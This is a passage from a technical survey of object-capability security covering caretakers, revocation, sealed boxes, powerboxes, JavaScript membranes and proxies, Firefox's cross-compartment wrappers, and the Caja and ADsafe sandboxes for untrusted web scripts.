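The caretaker protects Carol only if Carol doesn't hand out a reference to herself. The caretaker returns Carol's answers to Bob unchanged, so if an answer contains a reference to Carol, Bob can use it to send her messages directly, bypassing Alice's gate.

This can happen without malice. Many JavaScript libraries let programmers chain calls, as in `log.write("one").write("two")`, which works because each `write` returns the log. If a caretaker returned every answer unchanged, Bob would get the bare log after one call. Carol could also leak herself through an argument, if Bob passes her an object to notify of changes and she includes a reference to herself in the notification.

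Alice therefore has to know something about Carol's code before using a caretaker. Miller accepts this limit and, for cases where Alice can't rely on Carol, offers the membrane, which also wraps the references that pass through it. A caretaker is enough for the log, because `read` returns only a list of strings and `size` returns a number.

### The dispute over revocation

Although Redell had published the caretaker in 1974, later papers stated that capability systems can't revoke access. Chander, Dean and Mitchell wrote in 2001 that with capabilities "delegation is trivial, and revocation is infeasible". They thought so because once Bob holds a reference, no other object can remove it, not even the one that created the object it points to.

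Miller and colleagues agree that nobody can take back the reference itself. Bob still holds `carol2` after Alice disables it, but can no longer affect Carol through it. Miller and Shapiro attribute the disagreement to the difference between permission and authority. Chander, Dean and Mitchell analysed only permissions. Bob never had permission to invoke Carol, so by that measure there was nothing to revoke, and his permission to invoke the caretaker never changed. Alice removed Bob's authority over Carol, which depends on how the caretaker behaves. Anyone who ignores behaviour in the analysis has to allow for the possibility that the caretaker will give Bob a reference to Carol, although the caretaker's code plainly doesn't. Miller and Shapiro add that, as far as they know, none of those who called revocation impossible found a flaw in Redell's reasoning.

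Counting only permissions can mislead an investigator too. In 1984, Karger and Herbert proposed giving a security officer a list of everyone with permission to use a compromised object. If Alice had given Bob a caretaker for Carol, Bob would be missing from Carol's list. Miller concludes that such a list becomes useless as soon as people follow good security practice, even if nobody is malicious or careless.

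Miller and Shapiro are right that capability systems can revoke access, since a caretaker does it in a few lines. But the critics' concern still partly holds, because Alice has to plan for revocation before she gives Bob access. If she gives him a direct reference to Carol, she can't put a caretaker in front of it afterwards, whereas the owner of a file with an access list can remove a name at any time. The security officer's question is also harder to answer, because someone has to trace references through every wrapper and read the wrappers' code.

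### Sealed boxes

Sometimes a capability has to pass through a component that should not be able to use it at all. A programmer can then seal it in a box that only the holder of a matching unsealer can open. James Morris described sealing in 1973. In Hardened JavaScript, a simple version looks like this:

```
function makeSealerPair() {
  const contents = new WeakMap();
  function seal(value) {
    const box = harden({});
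    contents.set(box, value);
    return box;
  }
  function unseal(box) {
    if (!contents.has(box)) throw Error("wrong box");
    return contents.get(box);
  }
  return harden({ seal, unseal });
}
```

The box is an empty object. Its contents are in a private table, `contents`, which uses the box as a key. A component needs both the box and `unseal` to get the contents, but with the box alone it can still store the box or pass it on. Each call to `makeSealerPair` creates a new table, so one pair's unsealer can't open another pair's boxes.

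Attenuation is useful for digital money. In a Joe-E example from Mettler and colleagues, a `Currency` object carries the power to create money, while a `Purse` can only hold and transfer it. The `takeFrom` method moves money from one purse to another after checking that both use the same currency, the amount isn't negative, the source has enough, and the new total fits in the variable that stores it. To pay ten coins without exposing the rest, a player can create an empty purse, move ten coins into it, and hand over that purse.

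To take money, a purse must reduce the balance of another purse. Java allows this because objects of the same class can use each other's private fields. Objects made from closures, as in E, can't, and a public method for reducing the balance would let anyone who holds a purse destroy its money. With sealing, each purse can give out a sealed box that contains its function for reducing the balance, and all purses of the same currency share the unsealer. The receiving purse opens the box, reduces the other purse's balance, and adds the amount to its own. A customer can obtain the box but can't open it. The purse rejects a box from another currency because its unsealer can't open it.

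Unlike the wrappers above, a sealed box and its unsealer together give access that neither gives alone. An analyst therefore can't work out what two components could do together by adding up what each could do separately.

### Letting the user's choice grant access

All these patterns assume that some program knows which access to hand over. Often only the user knows, as with Solitaire's score file.

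A powerbox solves this by letting the user choose a file and grant access to it in one step. It is a trusted component that can access the user's files and displays the dialog for opening them. The application has no access to the files and holds only a reference to the powerbox.

1. The user clicks "Open", and the application asks the powerbox for a file.
2. The powerbox displays the dialog. The application can't see the list of files or choose one.
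3. The user picks a file.
4. The powerbox gives the application a capability to that file alone.

Users already pick files this way, so they don't have to answer a separate permissions question. This works like the Unix `cat` example, except that the powerbox opens the file instead of the shell. Miller notes that double-clicking a file or dragging it onto a program can also grant access.

Adding a powerbox to existing software can be awkward. *Announce*, a 2005 mailing-list post, describes one for programs that use Gtk, a toolkit for building windows and menus. It was part of Plash, a system for running Linux programs with less authority. Gtk's file dialog belongs to the application, whose code is written to treat it like any other window. The patch moved the dialog to a separate powerbox manager and turned the command to show it into a request to that manager, but most other window operations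 had no effect. The patch had received only limited testing. The University of Cambridge Computer Laboratory also began work on a powerbox for the KDE desktop as part of Capsicum, its project for adding capabilities to Unix.

A powerbox can't check whether the user has chosen wisely. If a program displays a misleading request and the user picks a private file, the powerbox will hand it over. A file dialog also doesn't suit every kind of access. An email program has to reach its mail server every day, and Miller expects the user to grant that access once, when setting up the program.

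### CapDesk and the DarpaBrowser

E's developers tested these ideas in CapDesk, a desktop that Marc Stiegler created to run applications written in E. CapDesk starts an application with little authority, and the user adds more by choosing files. The application's first module can then divide what it receives among the other modules. For example, an email program can withhold the address book from its mathematics library, which doesn't need it.

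Older programs can't divide their authority this way, so researchers at HP Labs built a separate system, Polaris, which runs a Windows program such as Excel in its own user account with few rights. When the user opens a spreadsheet, Polaris gives that account access to the file. According to Miller, Polaris users routinely left macros on because a malicious spreadsheet could no longer reach their other files. Inside Excel, however, every macro and library still has all of Excel's authority.

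Miller argues that restricting authority at several levels multiplies the benefit, because each level removes part of what the one above left exposed. He acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to measure the effect. CapDesk needs all of the user's authority in order to hand out parts of it. A flaw in CapDesk would therefore expose all of that authority, as would any program the user runs outside it.

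The DarpaBrowser, which runs under CapDesk, was a harder test. Its designers assumed the plug-in that displays web pages might be malicious and tried to give it only what it needed to do this. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for a security review, which David Wagner and Dean Tribble completed in 2002. Miller, who had worked on the browser, reports that the reviewers found many vulnerabilities. Tribble had written papers with Miller, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the approach.

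Attenuation can't make up for faults like the unsafe methods the reviewers found on E's list, because a wrapper that restricts access to a file doesn't protect it if the plug-in can reach the same file through a library call. Four years after the review, Miller still described the DarpaBrowser as a proof of concept and not yet a practical browser.

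## Membranes: wrapping everything that passes through

A caretaker doesn't control the objects that its target returns. Suppose Alice holds `archive`, an object that manages a company's logs, and its method `open` returns the log for a given month. Alice puts a caretaker in front of the archive and gives it to Bob, who calls `open("march")`. The caretaker returns the log unchanged, so Bob now holds a direct reference to it. When Alice disables the caretaker, Bob can't open any more logs, but he can keep using the March log.

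This leak happens even if the archive never gives out a reference to itself. Alice could write a caretaker that also wraps whatever `open` returns, but she would have to find every method that returns an object, both in the archive and in everything reachable from it, and revise her wrapper whenever a programmer added another such method. A membrane automatically wraps every capability that passes through it in either direction, so Alice can revoke them all together.

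### Miller's makeMembrane

Miller's membrane is a short extension of his caretaker. The version below omits the body of the gate, which is unchanged.

```
def makeMembrane(target) {
    var enabled := true                            # 1
    def wrap(wrapped) {                            # 2
        if (Ref.isData(wrapped)) {                 # 3
            return wrapped
        }
        def caretaker {                            # 4
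            match [verb, args] {
                if (enabled) {
                    def wrappedArgs := map(wrap, args)         # 5
                    wrap(E.call(wrapped, verb, wrappedArgs))   # 6
                } else {
                    throw("disabled")
                }
            }
        }
        return caretaker
    }
    def gate { ... }
    return [wrap(target), gate]                    # 7
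}
```

1. One switch controls the whole membrane.
2. `wrap` takes any value that is about to cross and returns what the other side should receive.
3. Plain data, such as a number or a piece of text, crosses as it is.
4. For anything else, `wrap` creates a new caretaker that uses the shared switch.
5. When a message arrives, the caretaker wraps each argument before passing it on.
6. It then sends the message to the real object and wraps the answer.
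7. Alice gets a wrapper for her original object, and the gate.

The membrane starts as a single wrapper and grows as objects cross it, so Alice doesn't have to list in advance what it should cover. Miller notes that this simplified code has the security properties he wants but is too inefficient for practical use.

### Following a callback through the membrane

The membrane must wrap arguments as well as answers because an argument can be a callback, an object that the other side will call later. Suppose the archive also has a `watch` method that takes a listener and notifies it of every new log entry. Alice has given Bob `archive2`, the archive's wrapper.

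1. Bob sends `watch(listener)` to `archive2`.
2. The membrane wraps Bob's listener, creating `listener2`, and sends `watch(listener2)` to the archive.
3. The archive stores `listener2` and returns a ticket, an object whose `cancel` method ends the subscription. Bob receives a wrapper, `ticket2`.
4. Later, someone adds the entry "server restarted" to the March log. The archive sends `listener2` the message `added("server restarted", marchLog)`, which includes a reference to the log itself.
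5. `listener2` came from the same `wrap` function, so it wraps its arguments too. The text crosses unchanged, but the log becomes `marchLog2`.
6. Bob's listener receives `added("server restarted", marchLog2)`. If it returns an object, the membrane wraps that object for the archive.

If the membrane had not wrapped Bob's listener before passing it to the archive in step 2, the archive would have sent `marchLog` directly to Bob in step 4.

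When Alice disables the gate, `archive2`, `ticket2` and `marchLog2` stop working for Bob. `listener2` also stops working for the archive, so the archive's next notification to it produces an error. Since Bob can no longer cancel his subscription, the archive's code has to catch that error and remove the listener. Otherwise, the error could keep other clients from getting their notifications.

The switch affects only messages that arrive after Alice turns it off. The code above doesn't check the switch again before returning an answer, so if she turns it off while the archive is still working on a call from Bob, he still receives the result. He can use it if it is plain data, but if it is an object, he gets a wrapper that is already disabled.

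### Why data passes unwrapped

Wrapping text would achieve little, because a useful wrapper would have to let Bob read the text, and he could then copy it. Miller's comment in the code describes data as "irrevocable knowledge", since neither a membrane nor a caretaker can take back what Bob has read.

What counts as data depends on the language. In JavaScript, strings and numbers count as data, but arrays don't, because code can change their contents. If a log's `read` method returned its original array instead of a copy, a membrane would wrap the array, and Bob would lose access to it on revocation. Until then, he could erase the log through the wrapper. A membrane that only forwards and revokes lets Bob do everything he could do with the real objects, so Alice still has to attenuate what she puts behind it.

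### Intercepting every operation in JavaScript

In E, sending a message is the only thing code can do to an object, so one `match` clause intercepts everything. JavaScript code can also read, assign and delete properties, list them, and construct new objects from a function, among other operations. In *Proxies*, Van Cutsem and Miller (2010) proposed intercepting these operations with a proxy, an object that stands in for another. The program that creates the proxy supplies a handler, whose methods, called traps, run when code uses the proxy. For example, reading `proxy.x` runs the handler's `get` trap. *On the design of the ECMAScript Reflection API* describes their revised design, which has 15 traps. Proxies later became part of standard JavaScript.

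All traps are optional. If the handler lacks one, the operation goes straight to the target, the object the proxy stands in for. A membrane with a `get` trap but no deletion trap would therefore let Bob delete properties after Alice had revoked his access.

To avoid writing the same check 15 times, Van Cutsem and Miller make the handler a proxy too. JavaScript uses a handler in only one way, by looking up a trap by name. The handler's own handler therefore needs only a `get` trap, and every operation on the outer proxy goes through it:

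```
const handler = new Proxy({}, {
  get(unused, trapName) {
    if (!enabled) throw Error("revoked");
    return (shadow, ...args) =>
      wrap(Reflect[trapName](target, ...args.map(wrap)));
  }
});
```

The built-in object `Reflect` has a function for each trap, and each function performs the corresponding operation on a real object. If Bob evaluates `"x" in proxy`, JavaScript looks up the `has` trap. The code checks the switch, then returns a function that calls `Reflect.has` on the target and wraps the result.

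The full version also catches exceptions and wraps them before rethrowing them. Otherwise, an exception could carry a live object across the membrane, much as Chuck's exception could have exposed Bob's private capability if Joe-E had allowed it.

### One wrapper per object

Miller's short version creates a new wrapper every time an object crosses the membrane. If the archive returns the March log twice, Bob gets two wrappers, and JavaScript's `===`, which tests whether two references point to the same object, returns `false` for them. If Bob passes a wrapper back, the archive receives a wrapper around that wrapper instead of its own log.

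Ordinary programs break as a result. Suppose a client tries to stop watching the archive by calling `unwatch(listener)` with the same listener as before. The membrane wraps the listener again, the archive doesn't find the new wrapper in its list, and the notifications continue. Sealed boxes fail too. If the archive gives Bob a sealed box and he later returns it, the unsealer looks for a wrapper in its table of boxes, doesn't find it, and reports that the box is the wrong one.

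A proxy can't fix this by intercepting the comparison, because Van Cutsem and Miller chose not to provide a trap for `===`. Programmers rely on the comparison to give a consistent answer, and comparing two objects should not give either one access to the other. The membrane must instead make sure that each side sees only one reference for each object. It does this with two tables, `toOutside` and `toInside`, which record what the other side should receive for each object that has crossed:

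```
function cross(value, there, back) {
  if (isPrimitive(value)) return value;
  if (there.has(value)) return there.get(value);
  const wrapper = makeWrapper(value, there, back);
  there.set(value, wrapper);
  back.set(wrapper, value);
  return wrapper;
}
```

The membrane calls `cross(value, toOutside, toInside)` for an object on its way out, and swaps the two tables for an object on its way in. The first time the March log goes out, the function creates a wrapper and records the pair in both tables. The next time, it finds the existing wrapper in `toOutside`. If Bob sends the wrapper back in, the function finds the real log in `toInside`, so the archive gets its own object. These lookups also allow the sealed box to open and `unwatch` to find the listener.

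The same lookup applies to `this`, the reference a JavaScript method uses to access its own object. When Bob calls a method on a wrapper, JavaScript passes the wrapper as `this`. Unless the membrane replaces it with the real object, the method has to reach its own properties through two layers of wrapping.

The tables have to be weak maps. An ordinary map would keep in memory every object that had ever crossed the membrane, for as long as the map existed. An entry in a weak map doesn't keep its key alive, even if the stored value refers back to that key, as a wrapper refers to its target. JavaScript had no weak maps in 2010, and Van Cutsem and Miller wrote that nobody could build these tables in it without leaking memory. JavaScript later gained both weak maps and proxies. When Alice revokes a membrane, the membrane can drop both tables, which lets the garbage collector reclaim objects that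 only the membrane was keeping in memory.

### Frozen objects and the shadow target

JavaScript programs can freeze an object so that nobody can add, remove or reassign its properties, and other code may rely on this. For example, a payment program might receive a frozen object, `limits`, check that `limits.perDay` is acceptable, and read it again when making a payment. If a proxy could pass as frozen and still return 100 the first time and 1,000,000 the second, the check would be useless.

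The 2010 design prevented this by giving a proxy's handler two options when a program tried to freeze the proxy. The handler could refuse, or it could supply a full list of the proxy's properties. If it supplied the list, JavaScript turned the proxy into an ordinary frozen object and never used the handler again. A membrane therefore couldn't present a frozen object as frozen and keep control of it.

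In the later design, Van Cutsem and Miller let the proxy keep its handler but have JavaScript check the handler's results against the target. If the target has a property that can never change, the proxy must return the same value or the operation throws an exception, so nobody has to trust the handler's author.

This rule creates a problem for membranes. Suppose the archive holds its current log in a frozen object:

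```
const status = Object.freeze({ current: marchLog });
```

When Bob reads `current` through the membrane, he should get a wrapper for the March log. But if the proxy's target is `status`, the rule requires the proxy to return `marchLog` itself. Returning the real log would leak it, and returning the wrapper would throw an exception.

The solution is to give the proxy a different target, known as a shadow target. It starts as an almost empty object that belongs to the membrane, and the handler carries out Bob's operations on the real `status`. Before the handler reports a property that can never change, it copies that property to the shadow with the wrapped value:

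1. Bob reads `current` through the proxy.
2. The handler finds `marchLog` in the real object and gets its wrapper, `marchLog2`.
3. The handler defines a permanent property `current` on the shadow, with `marchLog2` as its value.
4. The handler returns `marchLog2`. JavaScript compares this with the shadow, finds the same value and gives it to Bob.

This works only if the membrane keeps one wrapper per object. Otherwise, Bob's second read would produce a new wrapper that didn't match the one on the shadow, and JavaScript would throw an exception. The handler also has to keep the shadow up to date. If code inside the membrane freezes another object, the handler has to give that object's shadow the same permanent properties before Bob can see the object as frozen.

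The shadow must also be the right kind of object. A function's wrapper needs a function as its shadow, because JavaScript lets code call a proxy only if the proxy's target is a function. A shadow is also a safer target than the real object if the membrane's author forgets a trap, because the operation then falls through to the shadow.

### Distortions

Because a membrane intercepts every operation, it can apply distortions as well as revoke access. A distortion is a rule that makes a wrapper behave differently from the object behind it. For example, the membrane could hide the archive's `delete` method, record each call in an audit log, or reject calls with unsuitable arguments. The membrane applies its rules to each new wrapper, so one ban on writing could cover every log that Bob reaches through the archive. Without the membrane, Alice would need a separate facet for each log.

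es-membrane is a JavaScript library for writing such rules, which Alexander J. Vincent created so that different Firefox add-ons could each have their own view of the same document. According to its documentation, *The concepts driving a membrane*, a membrane can connect more than two groups of objects. A programmer can hide chosen properties, or keep any new properties that one group adds out of the other groups' view. The programmer can also supply a listener that runs when the membrane creates a wrapper and adjusts the wrapper before anyone receives it.

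If one of these listeners accidentally throws an exception, es-membrane catches it and continues with the next listener. A listener that fails before it hides a property can leave that property exposed, because a wrapper with no special rules mirrors its object exactly. To withhold the wrapper, a programmer has to call a separate method, `throwException`.

Salesforce's observable-membrane library uses membranes for a purpose unrelated to security. It wraps an application's data and reports changes to it, so that a web framework can redraw the screen when needed. As in a security membrane, nested objects are wrapped automatically, which allows changes deep inside them to be detected.

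Programmers also use proxies to enforce contracts, which are conditions on the values that code may pass or store. Keil, Guria and colleagues (2015), in *Transparent Object Proxies for JavaScript*, show how this can go wrong when wrappers and the objects behind them circulate in the same code. In their example, a function gives a bonus to two accounts, but only once if they are the same account:

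```
function addBonus(first, second, amount) {
  first.balance += amount;
  if (first !== second) second.balance += amount;
}
```

A programmer wraps one reference to an account in a contract that forbids negative balances. Calling `addBonus` with the wrapper, the plain account and a bonus of 40 adds the bonus twice, raising the balance by 80, because the wrapper and the account count as different objects. The contract therefore changes the program's result even though no balance is ever negative. Keil and colleagues found that comparisons between wrappers and plain objects also occur in realistic programs.

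They propose proxies that compare as equal to their targets, and report that adding them to Firefox's JavaScript engine had no statistically significant effect on its benchmark speed. They accept that a membrane doesn't need this change, because code on each side never has both an object and its wrapper. Membranes avoid the bonus error only as long as that separation holds, so a programmer who adds a membrane to an existing program has to find any references that already bypass it.

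### Firefox's wrappers

Firefox uses the same technique on a much larger scale. Much of the browser's interface is written in JavaScript that runs with enough privilege to take over the user's computer, and this code has to work with objects from web pages that may be hostile. According to Mozilla's *Script Security*, Firefox divides objects among separate areas of memory called compartments (Hardened JavaScript uses this word for something else). Code can refer directly only to objects in its own compartment. For an object in another compartment, it gets a proxy called a cross-compartment wrapper.

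Firefox chooses the wrapper by comparing the privileges of the two sides. A web page's privileges depend on its origin, the combination of protocol, host name and port in its address.

| Code using the object | Owner of the object | Wrapper | What the code can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | Page from the same origin | Transparent | Use everything |
| Web page | Page from another origin | Cross-origin | Use a few properties of the window and its address |
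| Browser interface | Web page | Xray | Use the object without seeing the page's changes to built-in behaviour |
| Web page | Browser interface | Opaque | Nothing |

These wrappers have the structure of a membrane, but they enforce a rule about who owns the code, so Firefox does not follow the capability model throughout. A page needs more than a reference to use an object from another origin.

The Xray wrapper is a distortion that protects the more powerful side. Mozilla's *Xray Vision* gives the example of `window.confirm`, which asks the user to approve something and returns the answer. A hostile page can replace it with a function that always returns `true`. If the browser's code called that function to confirm a money transfer, it would be a confused deputy, acting without the user's approval. An Xray wrapper gives the browser's code the original `confirm`. Firefox stores the standard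 form of page objects in C++, so the wrapper can access that form directly and bypass the page's changes.

Plain JavaScript objects and arrays have no separate C++ form, so Mozilla had to write special rules for them. The Xray wrapper shows their data but hides their functions and any properties that run code when read. The browser's code can turn off this protection for an object when it needs access to all of its properties. This also turns it off for every object reached through those properties, so a programmer who does this for a window can no longer rely on anything in it.

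### What wrapping costs

Van Cutsem and Miller timed a simple forwarding proxy in 2010, using an unoptimised prototype in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Reading a property took 0.73 microseconds through the proxy and 0.39 directly. Function calls took 1.29 times as long, and listing an object's properties took 2.53 times as long. Objects that weren't proxies showed no significant slowdown. A membrane adds more overhead than a simple proxy because it also has to look up or create a wrapper for each object that crosses it.

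Measurements from Firefox show how much that can matter. In Mozilla's bug tracker, a developer describes a test that accessed a property, which took about 5 milliseconds on an ordinary object and 140 on an object from another compartment. An attempted improvement reduced the 140 milliseconds only to 120. When the property held an integer, which needs no wrapper, the same change cut the time from 110 milliseconds to 9. Most of the remaining 120 milliseconds therefore came from wrapping the result. In another bug report, *Calling another compartment's Array constructor is too slow*, a developer points out that every such call creates two objects, the array and its wrapper.

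Compartments also made Firefox faster. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Wagner, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the browser used the wrappers to identify which objects in a compartment were in use from outside, so that its garbage collector could clean up one compartment without searching the rest of the browser's memory. A JavaScript benchmark ran 6% faster with one tab open and 36% faster with 50 tabs open, when the collector's pauses were also 75% shorter. These gains come from collecting compartments separately and don't show how much time it takes to use an object through a wrapper.

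Firefox later gave every global object, which holds a page's or frame's top-level variables, its own compartment. A page with ten embedded frames therefore had eleven compartments, even if everything came from one website. In *Same-compartment realms*, de Mooij (2018) called the resulting wrapper overhead "a serious performance cliff". Mozilla's developers changed Firefox to let related pages and frames from the same origin share a compartment, a change Mozilla lists as fixed in Firefox 67. One test had run much slower across frames than within a frame in Firefox 65. After the change, the developers measured similar times for both, although they noted that the compiler was probably moving work out of the test's loop.

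The wrappers Mozilla removed had allowed full access, so removing them did not weaken the separation between origins. A membrane's overhead depends on how many objects cross it, which is a reason to put one only where the two sides differ in what they may do.

### What a membrane can't control

Miller writes that a membrane separates Bob and Carol "even if they both strive to remain connected". That requires every path between them to go through the membrane. In ordinary JavaScript, all code in one environment shares built-in objects such as `Array.prototype`, which supplies the methods of every array. If both sides run in that environment, Carol can bypass the membrane in one line:

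```
Array.prototype.dropbox = carol;
```

Bob can then read `[].dropbox` and get Carol herself. The membrane cannot intercept this, because neither of them has used a wrapper. E has no such shared mutable objects, and Hardened JavaScript freezes the built-in ones. Van Cutsem and Miller also assume a safe subset of JavaScript, such as Caja, when they suggest putting untrusted web code inside a membrane. They propose wrapping `eval`, the function that runs new code, so that the untrusted code starts behind the membrane and never holds an unwrapped reference to the page.

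A membrane also does not stop Bob's code from looping forever, in which case Alice's program may never get to call `disable`. Separate operating-system processes protect better against this, but Wagner and colleagues point out that each process needs extra memory and that pages sometimes have to refer to one another's objects. They regard compartments and processes as compatible. Firefox has used both since 2016, when Mozilla moved the browser's interface into a different process from web pages.

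Covering every operation of a large language is difficult even for experts. A membrane that hides a property has to hide it from reads, the `in` operator, and every way of listing properties, because a single inconsistent trap will reveal it. Before Firefox 4, the browser's developers had to insert wrappers by hand at the right places in its C++ code, and one omission could expose an object. Compartments let the engine insert wrappers everywhere automatically, but the wrappers' rules could still have gaps. Until Firefox 31 and 32, Xray protection didn't cover most built-in JavaScript objects that aren't part of the DOM. A hostile page could redefine `getFullYear` to return 1000 for every date, then send a date to the browser's code in an event. When that code called `getFullYear` on the date, it would run the page's version.

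## Caja: translating untrusted web code into a safe subset

Van Cutsem and Miller could assume a safe subset of JavaScript in 2010 because a team at Google had already built one for sites that wanted to host outside developers' applications. Facebook opened its pages to these developers in May 2007. By July 2008, about 400,000 developers had built some 33,000 applications in Facebook's markup language, according to Van Acker and Sabelfeld's 2016 survey, *JavaScript Sandboxing*. Google, Yahoo and MySpace also wanted outside applications on their pages.

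A web page (the host) had two ways to include a stranger's script (the guest). It could put the guest in an iframe, a separate page nested inside the host. Browsers keep pages from different origins apart, so the guest couldn't harm the host, but the two couldn't share objects either. Or the host could load the script directly, which gave the guest all of the host's authority. *Caja* (Miller, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) points out that if a webmail program allowed scripts in messages, opening a message could be enough to delete the inbox. Most sites therefore removed scripts from outside content.

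Caja's designers wanted a host page to be able to run guest code with a guarantee that the code could use only the objects the host passed to it. According to *Google Caja*, a memoir by a team member, Miller had just joined Google from HP Labs when the project began, and Mike Samuel already had a prototype for adding extensions to Google Calendar. "Caja" is Spanish for "box" and also stands for "capabilities attenuate JavaScript authority".

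### How a script could reach the whole page

JavaScript already had closures, so a function could keep a variable private, as E's counter does. But the version of the time, ECMAScript 3, gave a script many ways to get references that nobody had passed to it:

- The global object. All scripts in a page share one object, `window`, which holds the global variables. Through it, a script can read cookies, read forms before the user submits them, and change anything on the screen.
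- `this` in plain functions. In the call `obj.f()`, `this` refers to `obj`. If code calls the same function as `f()`, `this` refers to the global object, so a script can get `window` without naming it. Google's *Global scope reachable via this from functions not invoked as methods* warns that this also happens when the host's own code carelessly calls a guest's function.
- Mutable built-ins. A script can replace `Object.prototype.toString`, and other code will then run the replacement whenever it converts an ordinary object to text. Hiding the names `Object` and `Array` doesn't help because, as Google's *Global Object Poisoning* explains, writing `{}` or `[]` refers to them implicitly.
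- `eval` and `Function`. Both turn text into running code, which no checker can read beforehand. Every function also has a `constructor` property that leads to `Function`.
- Writable objects and prototypes. A program had no way to make its own objects read-only. Any code with a reference to an object could replace its methods, and any code that could reach a prototype could change every object that inherits from it.
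- Page elements. From any element, a script can move up from parent to parent until it reaches `document`, which represents the whole page. A host that gave a guest one box to draw in was giving it everything.

Browser makers could also add properties to the built-in objects and still comply with the standard. Some had added `eval` to `Object.prototype`, and such properties often did not appear when code listed an object's properties. A safe subset therefore had to block properties its designers did not know about.

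### A script's passage through Caja

Caja's translator, known as the cajoler, was a Java program that usually ran on a server. Suppose somebody submits this script for a weather gadget:

```
var count = 0;
function show(city) {
  count = count + 1;
  panel.title = weather.lookup(city);
}
show("Oslo");
```

1. The cajoler parses the text into a tree that represents the program's structure.
2. It rejects anything outside the subset. For example, it rejects `with`, a statement that makes it impossible to tell from the text which variable a name refers to. It also rejects names that end in two underscores, such as Firefox's `__proto__`, and any attempt to assign a new value to a declared function such as `show`. This script passes.
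3. It looks for free variables, which are names the script uses but doesn't declare. Here they are `panel` and `weather`. The cajoler turns each into a property of an object called `IMPORTS___`.
4. It inserts run-time checks wherever the script reads or writes a property or calls a function.
5. It wraps the result in a function, which Caja calls a module.

Under the rules in *Caja*, the output looks roughly like this:

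```
___.loadModule(function (___, IMPORTS___) {
  var count = 0;
  var show = ___.primFreeze(___.simpleFunc(function (city) {
    count = count + 1;
    ___.setPub(___.readPub(IMPORTS___, "panel"), "title",
      ___.callPub(___.readPub(IMPORTS___, "weather"),
        "lookup", [city]));
  }));
  ___.asSimpleFunc(show)("Oslo");
});
```

The function passed to `loadModule` has no free variables, so it can use only its own variables and its two parameters, `___` (Caja's library of checks) and the imports. The guest can't call the library directly, because the cajoler rejects names that end in underscores, as `___` does. The variable `count` needs no check because it is local.

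The host then runs the module and supplies an imports object containing `panel` and `weather`. If the gadget's author adds a line that uses `window`, the translated code looks up `window` in the imports object and gets `undefined`. E's loader works the same way. Each run of the module creates a separate instance. Two instances can communicate only if the host gives both the same mutable object.

The cajoler can't enforce every rule by reading the script. A guest might write `panel["const" + "ructor"]`, where the forbidden name doesn't appear. The cajoler turns this into a call to `readPub`, which receives the finished name when the program runs and blocks access to the property. `setPub` throws an exception if the guest tries to change a frozen object, and `asSimpleFunc` checks that the guest may call a value as a plain function.

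Caja made two exceptions to capability rules. Unlike Joe-E, it gave every guest the current time through `Date` and random numbers through `Math.random`. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that both can leak information. For example, a poor random number generator could let one guest work out how many numbers another had used.

### Cajita and Valija

Most JavaScript programmers write objects using `this`, which was the hardest part of the language to make safe. Caja lets such an object keep private data in properties whose names end in one underscore, and code may use those names only on `this`. That rule isn't enough on its own, as this example from *Caja* shows:

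```
function Cell(value) {
  this.x_ = "secret";
  this.value = value;
}
new Cell(function () { return this.x_; }).value();
```

The last line passes a function to the new cell, which stores it as a method. When the code calls that method, `this` refers to the cell, and the function returns the secret. To prevent this, Caja permits unnamed functions that mention `this` mainly in the definition of a class's methods, so the cajoler rejects the last line. If a program reads a method without calling it, Caja returns a wrapper that works only on the object the method came from.

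These wrappers slightly change how programs behave. If `a` and `b` are two points of the same class, `a.getX === b.getX` is true in ordinary JavaScript but false after translation. The designers wanted a translated program either to behave like the original or to stop with an error, and they listed the exceptions, including this one.

They also defined a stricter dialect, Cajita ("little box"), which has no `this` at all. Its objects are closures, like E's, and they recommended it for new code because its security is easier to understand. But each new object with ten methods requires ten new function objects, which Awad (2008), in *Cajita optimization strategy proposal*, called Cajita's main performance problem. The looser dialect was for existing code, and by 2009 the translator that accepted this larger subset was called Valija.

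Even the looser dialect excluded a lot of existing code. In 2010 Ficarra, a student working with the Caja team, investigated what prevented popular libraries such as MooTools, jQuery and Prototype from passing through the cajoler (*Google Caja*).

### Taming the page

A translated guest can only calculate until the host gives it objects. The host writes those objects in ordinary JavaScript, which the cajoler doesn't check. Miller and colleagues compare these objects to an operating system's system calls and advise providing only a few, because mistakes at this boundary are easy to make.

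Caja's library helped hosts to tame such objects. In a thread begun by Bruant (2013), in *A lighter, more easily deployable version of Caja*, the developer Jasvir Nagra gave an example that lets a guest display a message:

```
.api({ alert: caja.tame(caja.markFunction(
  function (m) { alert(m); })) })
```

The guest receives a function called `alert` that does what its name suggests and gives no access to `window`.

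Page elements needed much more work. Caja gave each guest a virtual document, a set of wrappers that looked like a whole page, although the guest occupied only one box on the real page. A guest that moved up from parent to parent could not get past the edge of its own box. The cajoler also translated the guest's HTML. *Some Thoughts Regarding Caja* (West, 2008) shows a search form turned into JavaScript calls that build it piece by piece. This let Caja control everything the guest put on the page, but the form no longer worked for visitors who had JavaScript switched off. West, who had recently worked at Yahoo, disliked this and preferred systems that only check a script.

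Nagra and Samuel (2010), in *On the (Same) Origin of Scripties*, argued that the virtual layer had a commercial advantage. A social network could give developers generous access at first and restrict it later, once it understood the threats, without changing the interface they used. It wouldn't have to wait for browser makers to fix anything or for developers to rewrite their programs.

The wrappers were slow, however. In the 2013 thread, Kevin Reid, another developer, attributed much of this to copying browser behavior exactly. For example, some lists of page elements update themselves whenever the page changes, so Caja's versions had to do the same. Reid suggested that removing upward navigation would have allowed a design closer to capabilities. Earlier versions had been more of a separate platform, but the team found that users didn't want that. Caja therefore had to imitate an interface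 that didn't follow capability rules, and the developers could make a mistake in any detail they imitated.

### Blocking a list of dangerous names

ADsafe, Dojo Secure and Jacaranda checked scripts without rewriting them. This suited advertising, where a publisher sells space to an advertising network that may resell it to another network before an advertiser buys it. Each company in the chain can run the same checker on the same script, but would find it difficult to verify that another company had translated a script correctly. Unmodified scripts also avoid the overhead of a check at every property access.

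Douglas Crockford's ADsafe bans `this`, `eval`, `with` and global variables, and gives the script a restricted `dom` object instead of direct access to the page. It rejects `a[i]`, because `i` might contain a dangerous property name, but allows `a[+i]`, because `+i` is always a number. For property names written out in the script, all three systems relied on lists of forbidden names, which their designers drew up by considering what a script could reach on an otherwise empty page.

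Real pages add their own properties to built-in objects. When a script reads a property of a string, JavaScript looks first on the string and then on `String.prototype`, so a method the host adds there appears on every string in the page, including the guest's, even though its name isn't on the list.

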